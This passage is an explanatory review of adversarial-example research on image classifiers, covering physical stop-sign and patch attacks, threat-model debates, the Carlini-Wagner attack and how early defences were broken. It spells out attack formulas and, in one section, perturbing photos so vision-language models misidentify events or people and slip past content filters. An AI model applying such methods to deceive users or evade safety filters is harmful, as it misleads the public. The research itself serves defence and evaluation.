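| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | American | 67% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

With so many frames wrong, a majority vote would have picked the wrong sign. But each figure from the stationary tests is based on 15 photographs, and some attacks succeeded only by a small margin. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the American classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31.

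The researchers also cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it, an advantage a real attacker would not have. When they cropped more loosely and at random, the share of pictures classified as the target sign fell to an average of 70% for the American classifier and 60% for the German one. If any wrong label counts as a success, the rates were 90% and 100%.

### Classifiers and detectors

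The Illinois group replied in October 2017 with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues). They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the pictures and videos of the altered signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real stop signs.

Lu and colleagues argued that nobody needs a classifier for cropped road signs except as part of a detector, and that detectors are harder to fool for three reasons. First, cropping a sign tightly and resizing it to a standard square removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the classifiers had hardly been tested on changing views. Second, a detector's boxes rarely fit an object exactly, so the pattern's position within the box varies slightly. Third, the sign classifiers used images of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas each of YOLO's predictions uses at least 64 by 64, so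 an attacker may have to change more pixels.

The test by Lu and colleagues does not distinguish between these reasons, or show that detectors are safe. Eykholt and colleagues had optimised the stickers against their own two classifiers, so the test measured only whether the stickers would transfer to detectors that nobody had attacked. Lu and colleagues claimed only that no one had yet shown a physical example that fooled a detector.

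That changed about two months later, in December, when Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) presented their own construction in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. It fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects, but needed large perturbations. They called the existence of such examples surprising. Eykholt and colleagues also reported extending their sticker attack to YOLO, this time without cropping.

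Fooling a car's detector does not necessarily fool the whole car, because the planning software may combine many frames or have other information about a junction. Researchers continued to debate how much the attacks matter to a complete vehicle. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes the risk to automated driving as huge.

### A patch for any scene

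The turtle and the stop sign each needed a pattern made for that object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used EOT to make a sticker that an attacker could put next to anything. If A(p, x, l, t) is the picture x with the patch p pasted in at location l after a transformation t, the attack maximises:

E[log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))]

The patch is optimised for average performance across random photographs, locations, sizes and rotations, so it cannot depend on what surrounds it. The patch can use any colours, unlike the universal perturbations of 2016, which changed every pixel of an image slightly.

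Brown and colleagues trained one patch on five ImageNet classifiers at once. In their demonstration, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. In digital tests, they pasted patches of different sizes onto 400 photographs, and the patches worked far better than pictures of a real toaster at the same sizes. A version disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of the effect.

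VGG-16 was one of the five networks the patch was trained on, so the banana demonstration was a white-box attack. On a phone app with an unknown model, the patch had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues had not adjusted the patch's colours for printing, which may have weakened it.

Brown and colleagues argued that the patch works because a classifier has to give one label to a scene that may contain several objects. The classifier therefore learns to pick the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real one. They expected a detector, by contrast, to report a toaster where the patch was and label the rest of the scene as usual.

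### Would a real attacker bother?

Brown and colleagues made the patch conspicuous because they thought attackers might not care whether anyone noticed it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) developed this into a general criticism of research on defences in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. From well over fifty papers, they inferred what they called the standard rules, under which the attacker receives a random picture from the dataset and may change it only by a small amount, as measured by a norm. They then looked for real systems whose attackers face this restriction, and sorted their examples by what the attacker has to preserve.

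| Restriction on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| The change must be impossible to notice | None found |
| The content must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must look ordinary | Entering a guarded area from which the attacker is banned |
| The input must deliver something | Spam and malware |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

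Some of these attackers already existed. People who pirated broadcasts cropped the video or filmed a television screen, and their viewers didn't mind. Spammers put their advertisements into images they designed from scratch to evade filters. The pirated videos and spam images count as adversarial examples in the broad sense, but neither group started from a random picture or tried to keep the change small.

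Gilmer and colleagues also examined the examples that defence papers used as motivation. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since some blow down in the wind. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can spray the number plate so that it overexposes in photographs. Someone who wants to impersonate an authorised person at a guarded checkpoint would do better with a realistic mask than with printed glasses, because the mask might also fool the guard. The argument for a mask is weaker where no guard is watching, but an attacker there has no need to be inconspicuous.

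The restriction to small changes also affects which defences look good. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They altered only the background around each digit, by any amount, and the network misread every digit. Another attack, which had no access to the network's weights, drew a line across the picture at a random angle and needed a median of six attempts to succeed. A person could still read all of these digits. Both attacks go far beyond the 0.3 limit, so they don't show that the defence fails within it, but a real attacker would not have to keep to that limit.

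The simplest attack is to submit ordinary, unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Defences that make a model less accurate on such pictures make this attack easier. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues defended misread more than twice as many ordinary pictures as a good undefended network.

Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced FGSM and was a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. A single FGSM step causes an error on most undefended networks, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than a rare mistake on an ordinary picture. He also defended research on small perturbations as basic science that might help security later. According to the paper, he and his co-authors had originally meant the norm limit as a toy problem that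 was easy to score, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions did not seem to carry over.

### What attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues reasoned mostly about what an attacker would choose, while *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined what attackers do. Its authors came from universities, security companies and Meta, and Apruzzese later said the project began at the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar. They point to abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and argue that this is why security staff have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

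In network intrusion detection, gradients may be of little use to an attacker. An outsider cannot see the weights of a company's network monitor or freely send it test inputs. The features it measures also constrain one another, so many gradient-based changes are impossible to make. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives these reasons and repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. Such attacks could still have happened, because a victim who finds a disguised attack may have no way to tell how the attacker designed it.

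*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied kinds of attack. All six applied to some systems in use, but researchers often assumed that the attacker had information that is seldom available in practice.

Some of the field's leading researchers who designed attacks came to share the critics' concern. In his slides *2021 attacks that matter* (2021), Nicholas Carlini urged researchers to work on real systems and noted that norm-limited perturbations don't matter for malware.

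### A necessary test

The usual reply to the critics is that a robust model must withstand small perturbations, whether or not anyone would attack it that way, because an attacker who can change a picture freely can also change it slightly. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call resistance to perturbations within a norm limit necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They add that the norm limit gave researchers a clear way to compare methods, which work on language models now lacks, and that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved.

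The logic is sound for a model on its own if the attacker can control its input precisely enough. A system containing the model may still be secure, since a car can have other ways to notice a junction. A defence that improves the score by making a network more robust to small changes may still leave its owner worse off if the network makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. That depends on how often attackers appear and what they do. Gilmer and colleagues' objection therefore applies more to papers that present a better score as better security than to the use of small perturbations to expose a weakness.

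### Pictures that mislead chatbots

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues described a setting in which an inconspicuous change to a picture would give an attacker a real advantage. People now ask vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, whether a news photograph is genuine or which product to buy. The team altered pictures so that such a model would misidentify what they showed and give a confident answer based on the error. The user sees an ordinary photograph and has no reason to suspect the answer.

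The researchers used old methods. They ran a standard iterative attack on several public image networks at once, as Liu and colleagues had done in 2016, and relied on the attack transferring to commercial models whose weights they did not have. In most tests they limited the perturbation to 8/255.

Researchers altered photographs of eight well-documented historical events and asked six models whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant, called them fake in 37.5% of its answers, and a version of Gemini 3 did so in 100%. In another test, the researchers altered pictures of ten public figures. Four models failed to name the right person in 84 to 96% of cases, but named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22 to 54%. The transfer experiments of 2016 had also caused errors more often than they produced the specific error the attacker wanted. Altered pictures also got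 past content filters that had rejected the originals.

These attacks meet the main practical objections to the earlier work. The attacker needs no access to the model, no camera has to capture the picture, and no simpler trick, such as knocking over a sign, has quite the same effect. But researchers carried out the attacks with pictures they picked by hand, and the results don't show that anyone has used the method to deceive the public.

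These attacks only partly meet Gilmer and colleagues' challenge to find a case where the change must be impossible to notice. A user who has never seen the original photograph cannot compare the two, so the altered one only has to look ordinary. Zhang and colleagues relied on this when they raised the limit on how much each pixel could change to 32/255 for some pictures with prominent text, which the models could otherwise read.

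## Why did the first defences fail?

Most of the defences that researchers proposed between 2015 and 2017 stopped the attacks their designers tried, but failed against attacks written specifically to defeat them. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, broke fourteen of these defences between July 2016 and November 2017. The first was defensive distillation, which had some of the best reported results.

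### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress a network. Engineers train a large network, record the probabilities it gives to each training picture, and use these "soft labels" to train a smaller one. Soft labels carry more information than ordinary ones. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, so the second network can learn that the two digits look alike. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure to make the second one harder to attack.

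The method relies on a number called the temperature, T, which divides the logits before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 give 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 at the ordinary temperature of 1, but 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at a temperature of 10. Defensive distillation has four steps:

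1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training pictures at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

To test defensive distillation, Papernot and colleagues used their own saliency map attack (JSMA), which could change up to 112 values per picture. They took 100 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to get each picture misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes. With a training temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that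 the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

Papernot and colleagues believed that distillation made the network smoother, so that small changes to a picture had less effect on its output. The slopes they measured seemed to confirm this. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, only 8 of the 10,000 test pictures had an average slope below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 7,908 after distillation at a temperature of 100. They also argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker who knew about it could use that knowledge. They acknowledged, however, that other attacks, including L-BFGS, might still work.

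### A gradient that rounds to zero

Papernot and colleagues began their mathematical argument for smoothness with the slope of a class's probability with respect to a pixel. This slope contains the factor 1/T, so raising the temperature T makes it smaller if the logits stay fixed. They reasoned that the network's weights would preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

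But the logits grow during training. The network is trained to produce the right probabilities, and at a temperature of 100 it can produce confident ones only by making its logits about 100 times larger, which cancels the factor 1/T. Carlini and Wagner checked this by adding up the absolute values of the logits for each picture. The average total was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at a temperature of 100.

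Suppose an ordinary network gives the correct class a logit 5 higher than a rival's. The rival's probability is then e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, times that of the correct class. A network trained at a temperature of 100 needs a gap of 500 to produce the same ratio. When the temperature goes back to 1, that gap gives a ratio of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The usual 32-bit format can't hold a positive number smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the rival's probability as exactly 0 and the correct class's as exactly 1.

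The slope of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1. An attack that follows these slopes therefore has no direction to follow. Yet dividing every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the boundaries between the classes are as close to the picture as before. The tiny slopes that Papernot and colleagues had measured resulted from this rounding problem and did not show that the network was more robust.

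This is gradient masking, in which a defence hides or spoils the gradients that attackers follow without removing the adversarial examples. The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 had a similar flat region by accident, and a 2018 study found masked gradients in many later defences. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) reports that some of distillation's designers later revised the method to try to avoid masking. They still valued it because the defender doesn't have to generate adversarial examples.

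Carlini and Wagner examined why each older attack had failed against distillation. L-BFGS and DeepFool failed because the gradient was zero. L-BFGS worked again if the attacker divided the logits by the temperature before applying softmax. JSMA had originally used the gradients of the logits, which do not vanish, but Papernot and colleagues had tested distillation with a version that used the probabilities.

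The original version also fails, but for a different reason. It treats a change in any logit as equally important, so it will not alter a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if doing so also raises a very unlikely class's logit by 15. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant changes. FGSM still failed after the attacker divided the logits by the temperature, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

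Carlini and Wagner first attacked defensive distillation by repairing a standard attack. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), they shrank the inputs to the softmax function and made two other minor changes. The modified attack made the network classify 96.4% of MNIST images as the chosen wrong digit, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

### Building a stronger attack

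A month later Carlini and Wagner published a new attack, which became a standard test for defences. Like the 2013 attack of Szegedy and colleagues, it looks for the smallest perturbation δ that produces a chosen label t, and it turns the condition on the label into a penalty. The new penalty is a function f that is zero or less only when the network gives the label t, and the attack minimises:

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

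Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f on ordinary networks. The best used the logits, Z:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, 0 )

The function f is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's logit. If the target's logit is 4 and the highest other logit is 7, f is 3. Once the target is ahead, f is 0 and the attack only has to make the perturbation smaller.

In one comparison on MNIST with random targets, this function always succeeded, while three of the functions based on probabilities succeeded in only 44 to 55% of attempts. Cross-entropy, the loss that earlier attacks had used, also always succeeded, but its perturbations were about a quarter larger. Probabilities work poorly because their slopes vary enormously. The average slope was about 2⁻²⁰ around the original picture and about 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly half a million times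 steeper. A value of c large enough to start the attack is therefore far too large later on, and the attack moves towards the target label without keeping the change small. Logits change much more evenly, so one value of c can work throughout.

The next problem is to keep the pixels valid. If the attack simply clips them after each step, it interferes with optimisers that use information from earlier steps. If the clipping is part of the function being minimised, a pixel that has gone past the limit has zero slope and can get stuck there. Carlini and Wagner avoided both problems with a change of variable. They let the attack adjust a new number wᵢ for each pixel and set:

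xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives mid-grey, and a w of 2 gives 0.98, which is nearly white. Because every value of w gives a valid pixel, the attack can use any standard optimiser. They chose one called Adam because it was the quickest of the three they tried, although all three found equally good solutions.

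The constant c sets how much weight the label gets relative to the distance. (In the 2013 attack, the constant multiplied the distance instead.) On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. The best choice was usually the smallest c that worked. The attack finds it by binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success.

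The final addition is a confidence margin, κ. The attack replaces the 0 in f with −κ:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

With κ = 0, the attack's objective rewards increasing the target's lead only until the target is ahead, but with κ = 10 it does so until the target leads by 10. The perturbation is then larger, but the result is more likely to fool another network.

The method described so far is the L2 version. For L0, the attack runs the L2 version, finds the pixel whose change contributes least, restores its original value and keeps it fixed from then on. It repeats this until it can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. For L-infinity, the attack penalises every change above a limit and lowers the limit by a tenth each time it succeeds. Minimising the largest change directly works badly, because the attack keeps reducing the change to one pixel while the change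 to another grows.

Most versions of the attack were 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks, but none took more than a few minutes per picture. The attacks also rounded the finished pictures to the 256 levels of an image file, a step that much of the earlier work had skipped.

### Success on every distilled network

With random target labels, all three versions succeeded on 100% of the pictures, against both ordinary networks and networks distilled at a temperature of 100. The table gives the average size of the perturbations.

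| Norm | Dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | MNIST | 16 | 19 |
| L0 (pixels) | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L-infinity perturbations had to be about 80% larger to fool a distilled network than an undistilled one. They were still small, and the average L-infinity perturbation, 0.023, is within the 8/255 (0.031) that researchers now usually allow.

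They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. As the temperature rose, the success rate of JSMA, the weaker attack, dropped quickly, as Papernot and colleagues had found. But the average distance to an adversarial example found by the new L2 attack did not change with temperature (the correlation was −0.05), so raising the temperature did not strengthen the defence against that attack.

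A second method didn't need the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a distilled one. Nearly all of them transferred at a confidence setting of κ = 40. Transfer between two ordinary networks required only κ = 20, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but didn't prevent it. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later argued that simpler attacks from before 2016 can also get past distillation.

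### Ten ways to detect an adversarial example

Because it was proving so hard to classify adversarial examples correctly, many researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from the first seven papers on the subject. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
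- A perfect-knowledge attacker has white-box access to the detector as well.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.

For the perfect-knowledge attack, they usually merged the classifier and the detector into one network with an extra class, "adversarial". If D is the detector's output, positive for a suspicious picture, the logit of the extra class is (D + 1) times the highest ordinary logit. If the highest ordinary logit is 10, a D of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 15, and the picture is rejected. With a D of −0.2, the extra class gets only 8, so the picture keeps its ordinary label. An attack that makes the merged network output the target label therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

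In the table, the numbers before and after an arrow are the average L2 sizes of the perturbation without and with the defence. The attacks in the last column for which the paper gives a success rate succeeded at least 98% of the time.

| Type | What the method does | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier | Retrains the network with an "adversarial" class | Detects 98.5% on MNIST | 2.05 → 2.26 |
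| Second classifier | Trains a separate detector on pictures | Detects 98% on MNIST | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Second classifier | Trains a detector on the network's inner layers | Detects 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Principal components | Looks for unusual components in the picture | Works on MNIST, not CIFAR-10 | Evaded by changing only the first components |
| Principal components | Lets the classifier see only the first components | Not reported | Easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
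| Principal components | Examines components of the inner layers | Detects 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Not needed |
| Statistical test | Compares a whole set of pictures with ordinary ones | Misses a set of 100 | Not needed |
| Statistical test | Checks whether the last hidden layer looks typical of the class | Works on MNIST, not CIFAR-10 | 2.05 → 3.81 on MNIST |
| Altered processing | Switches off random units and checks whether answers vary | Detects 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 → 3.68 on MNIST |
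| Altered processing | Blurs the picture | Undoes 80% of low-confidence examples | No increase |

Principal components are the directions in which a set of pictures varies most, in order of importance. One detector relied on the finding that adversarial examples put more weight on the last, least important components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the borders of MNIST pictures, which are almost always pure black. Attacks had turned the borders faintly grey, and this showed up in the last components because they mostly describe border pixels. The difference was a quirk of MNIST and disappeared on CIFAR-10.

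For 80% of the CIFAR-10 pictures tested, the check on the last hidden layer scored the adversarial example as more typical of its false class than the original was of its true class.

Attackers with limited knowledge did nearly as well as those with full knowledge. To test the retrained network with an extra class, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half the training data and the defender the other half. Examples made on the attacker's copy of the network fooled the defender's network 98% of the time. Their perturbations were only 4% larger than those needed when neither network was defended.

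The random-unit method, called dropout randomisation, was the only one that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. It still caught 60% of the examples from their first attack. The method measures uncertainty from probabilities, so again no single value of c worked well. They then sampled fixed networks, each with different units switched off, and looked for one perturbation that fooled them all. This succeeded 98% of the time, which showed that the first attack had made the defence look far stronger than it was.

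On CIFAR-10, dropout made the average perturbation needed to fool the network five times larger, about 1.1 in L2 distance. Carlini and Wagner said this was still imperceptible. It is more than twice the now usual L2 budget of 0.5, but the comparison is loose because they were aiming for chosen labels, which requires larger changes than causing any wrong label.

### Combining weak defences

If each defence catches some attacks, several together might catch nearly all. He, Wei, Carlini and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on three combinations in *Adversarial Example Defenses*.

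Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the picture if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. The two kinds of squeezing should complement each other, because reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy in detecting adversarial examples made with FGSM and JSMA.

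Reducing the colours also masks the gradient, since a small change to a pixel usually rounds back to the same colour. Warren He and colleagues avoided this problem by running the attack on the network without that step and checking whether each intermediate picture also worked with fewer colours. They started from many random points and kept the successful picture closest to the original. They fooled the complete detector on every picture they tried.

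| Defence | MNIST, average L2 | CIFAR-10, average L2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing only | 1.29 to 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colours only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, with detection | 4.76 | 0.601 |

(The smoothing range for MNIST covers the filters of two or three pixels; larger ones made the attack easier.)

He and colleagues described even the largest of these perturbations as very small. For MNIST this is doubtful, because Carlini and Wagner had judged that people begin to notice changes at around 3.8. In the CIFAR-10 column, the full defence took less distortion to beat than the part of it that reduces the number of colours. This is odd, because a picture that gets past the full detector should usually fool that part as well. The attack on that part probably missed smaller perturbations that would have worked.

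The second combination used a generalist classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on only some of the ten digits. It treated disagreement between them as a sign of attack. For every picture, He and colleagues made all the relevant specialists agree on a randomly chosen wrong digit, using perturbations 81% larger than those that fooled a single network.

For the third combination, they merged three of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner had broken separately and rejected a picture if any one of them objected. The average perturbation on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 without a defence to 0.18. Adding detectors helped little because examples made for one often fooled the others:

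| Examples made to fool | Separate detector | Inner-layer detector | Last-layer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Last-layer check | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The detectors did not fail independently, as they would need to for a combination to be much stronger than its parts. But the lowest rates in the table are only about one in five, so there was some diversity to exploit. *ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three transformations are too few to cover every kind of attack, and that a large and varied collection of weak defences can cover one another's gaps. The results of He and colleagues don't rule this out for larger collections, but they do show that such a collection would have to face an attack aimed at all its members at once.

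### MagNet and the attacker's own copy

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) took the attacker's knowledge more seriously than most designers of defences did. It uses autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input after passing it through a simpler internal form. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary pictures should reproduce those well and unusual ones badly, so MagNet rejects a picture if the reconstruction differs too much from it. On CIFAR-10 it also checks whether the classifier gives the picture and its reconstruction similar probabilities. If the picture passes, the classifier receives the reconstruction instead of the original.

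MagNet's reconstruction step is best at repairing low-confidence adversarial examples, which lie close to ordinary pictures, while its detector is best at rejecting high-confidence ones, which lie further away. Against Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, aimed at the classifier alone, MagNet rejected or correctly classified 99.5% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from 90.6% to 86.8%.

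Meng and Chen admitted that MagNet fails if the attacker knows its weights, since such an attack fooled the reconstruction step every time. They therefore proposed a grey-box threat model, in which the attacker knows everything about the defence except its final weights. They trained eight different autoencoders and had the defence pick one at random for each test. An attack computed on one autoencoder nearly always worked if the defence picked the same one, but otherwise the network was still right more than 90% of the time. Because the defence picked a different one seven times in eight on average, overall accuracy was about 80%.

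This test assumed that the attacker would prepare for only one autoencoder. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders and looked for perturbations that beat all of them. They also made their own detectors stricter than the defender's to leave a margin for error. Without using the real defence's weights, they beat it in 99% of attempts on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 perturbation rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

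In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner broke two other defences by applying the existing attack to the defended network. One defence trained the classifier on noisy pictures and capped the output of its units. The other, APE-GAN, used a network to clean each picture before classification. They found that the attack caused this network to make the adversarial pictures more distorted. Their average distance from the originals was 4.3 before cleaning and 5.8 after it.

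### Testing against yesterday's attacks

In most of machine learning, researchers can measure progress on a fixed test set because the data do not change in response to a better model. Designers of defences tested their work the same way. They generated adversarial examples with a known attack, usually one aimed at the undefended network, and reported how many the defence stopped. This measured only how well the defence handled that one attack. The inner-layer detector caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples, but only 81% of those from a stronger attack whose user did not know about the detector. A user who did know about it could evade it completely.

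A stronger existing attack would have exposed part of the problem. Carlini and Wagner found that six of the ten detection methods were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Breaking the others required an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. Designing one takes more work than running a standard program, since each defence may need its own loss function, and a poorly chosen one can make a weak defence look strong.

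### Did the attacks stay within the rules?

The attack on distillation stayed within the designers' threat model. Papernot and colleagues had assumed an attacker who could access the trained network directly or query it, and who could change up to 112 values in each picture. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed an average of 19 pixels on distilled MNIST networks. Their L2 and L-infinity results matter less to the original claim because the original experiments had not used those measures, although Papernot and McDaniel had since extended that claim to FGSM.

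There is a better case for the ten detection methods. The two second-classifier methods tested on MNIST did poorly on CIFAR-10, but their designers had made no claim about that dataset. The inner-layer components method was originally tested on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner tested it only on the two smaller datasets, arguing that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack. The researchers who proposed blurring had called it "overly simplistic".

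Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten methods because the designers had not released their code, and they found the inner-layer detector very difficult to train. Errors in the rebuilt versions might have made them easier to break than the originals, but are unlikely to explain the whole pattern of failures, because several of the rebuilt detectors matched their published results against weak attacks before failing against stronger ones.

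The attack on MagNet also stayed within the defence's stated assumptions. Meng and Chen had allowed the attacker to know its design and training data, which are enough to train copies. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) then broke MagNet with a less informed attacker in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*. This attacker didn't know that MagNet was there and worked only from the undefended classifier, the setting in which MagNet had looked strongest. The attack kept the L1 size of the perturbation (the sum of all the changes) small, instead of only the L2 size.

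The first defences were designed to stop attackers who knew how to compute gradients. Such people could be expected to read about the defence as well, so one that worked only against attackers who didn't know about it would probably not stop them. Most real attackers don't study a system so closely and use simple tactics, such as cropping a pirated video, but these defences weren't built to stop those tactics.

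## Which defences held up, and how far?

Two kinds of defence from this period, adversarial training and certified defence, have survived serious attack. In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training, and this works only if the attack used to generate them is strong enough. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the network's answer. Both protect only some inputs, and only against small perturbations. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on the main public leaderboard classified about 74% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 44% for the 2017 network whose approach it followed.

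### Why training on one-step attacks misled people

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) made adversarial training practical because it needs only one gradient per picture. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet. In every batch of 32 training pictures, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions computed from the network's current weights. Their attack took a single step towards the label the network rated least likely. They varied the perturbation size ε at random, because networks trained with one fixed ε resisted only attacks of that size.

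The table gives the accuracy of their Inception v3 networks, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step, least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial training looked almost perfect against the one-step attack but did almost nothing against iterative attacks. They still expected it to give some protection against black-box attackers, because iterative examples seldom transfer to other networks.

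They also found that a network trained on FGSM examples got 88.7% of FGSM-attacked pictures right but only 76.6% of ordinary ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and they concluded that the network had learned to identify the label from the perturbation. They called this label leaking and advised researchers not to test defences with one-step attacks that use the true label.

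Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explained the larger failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Training lowers the loss on whatever examples the one-step attack produces, and this can happen in two ways. The network can become robust, so that no nearby picture has a high loss. Or the loss can curve so sharply around each picture that the slope there no longer points towards the harmful changes. The attack then produces weak examples, and the training loss falls just as far.

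This is gradient masking again, but in defensive distillation the gradients had vanished. Here they were larger on average than an ordinary network's but pointed in poor directions for an attack. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could find on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the network Kurakin and colleagues had trained.

Tramèr and colleagues exposed the problem with a simple change to the attack. They used half the allowed perturbation for a random step, which moved the picture out of the curved region, and the other half for a gradient step from there. With ε = 16, this raised the defended network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that took two gradient steps caused only 58.3% error, so the first gradient was a worse guide than a random direction. The defence also failed against black-box attacks. One-step examples computed on an undefended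 network of a different design caused 36.3% error, more than those computed on the defended network itself.

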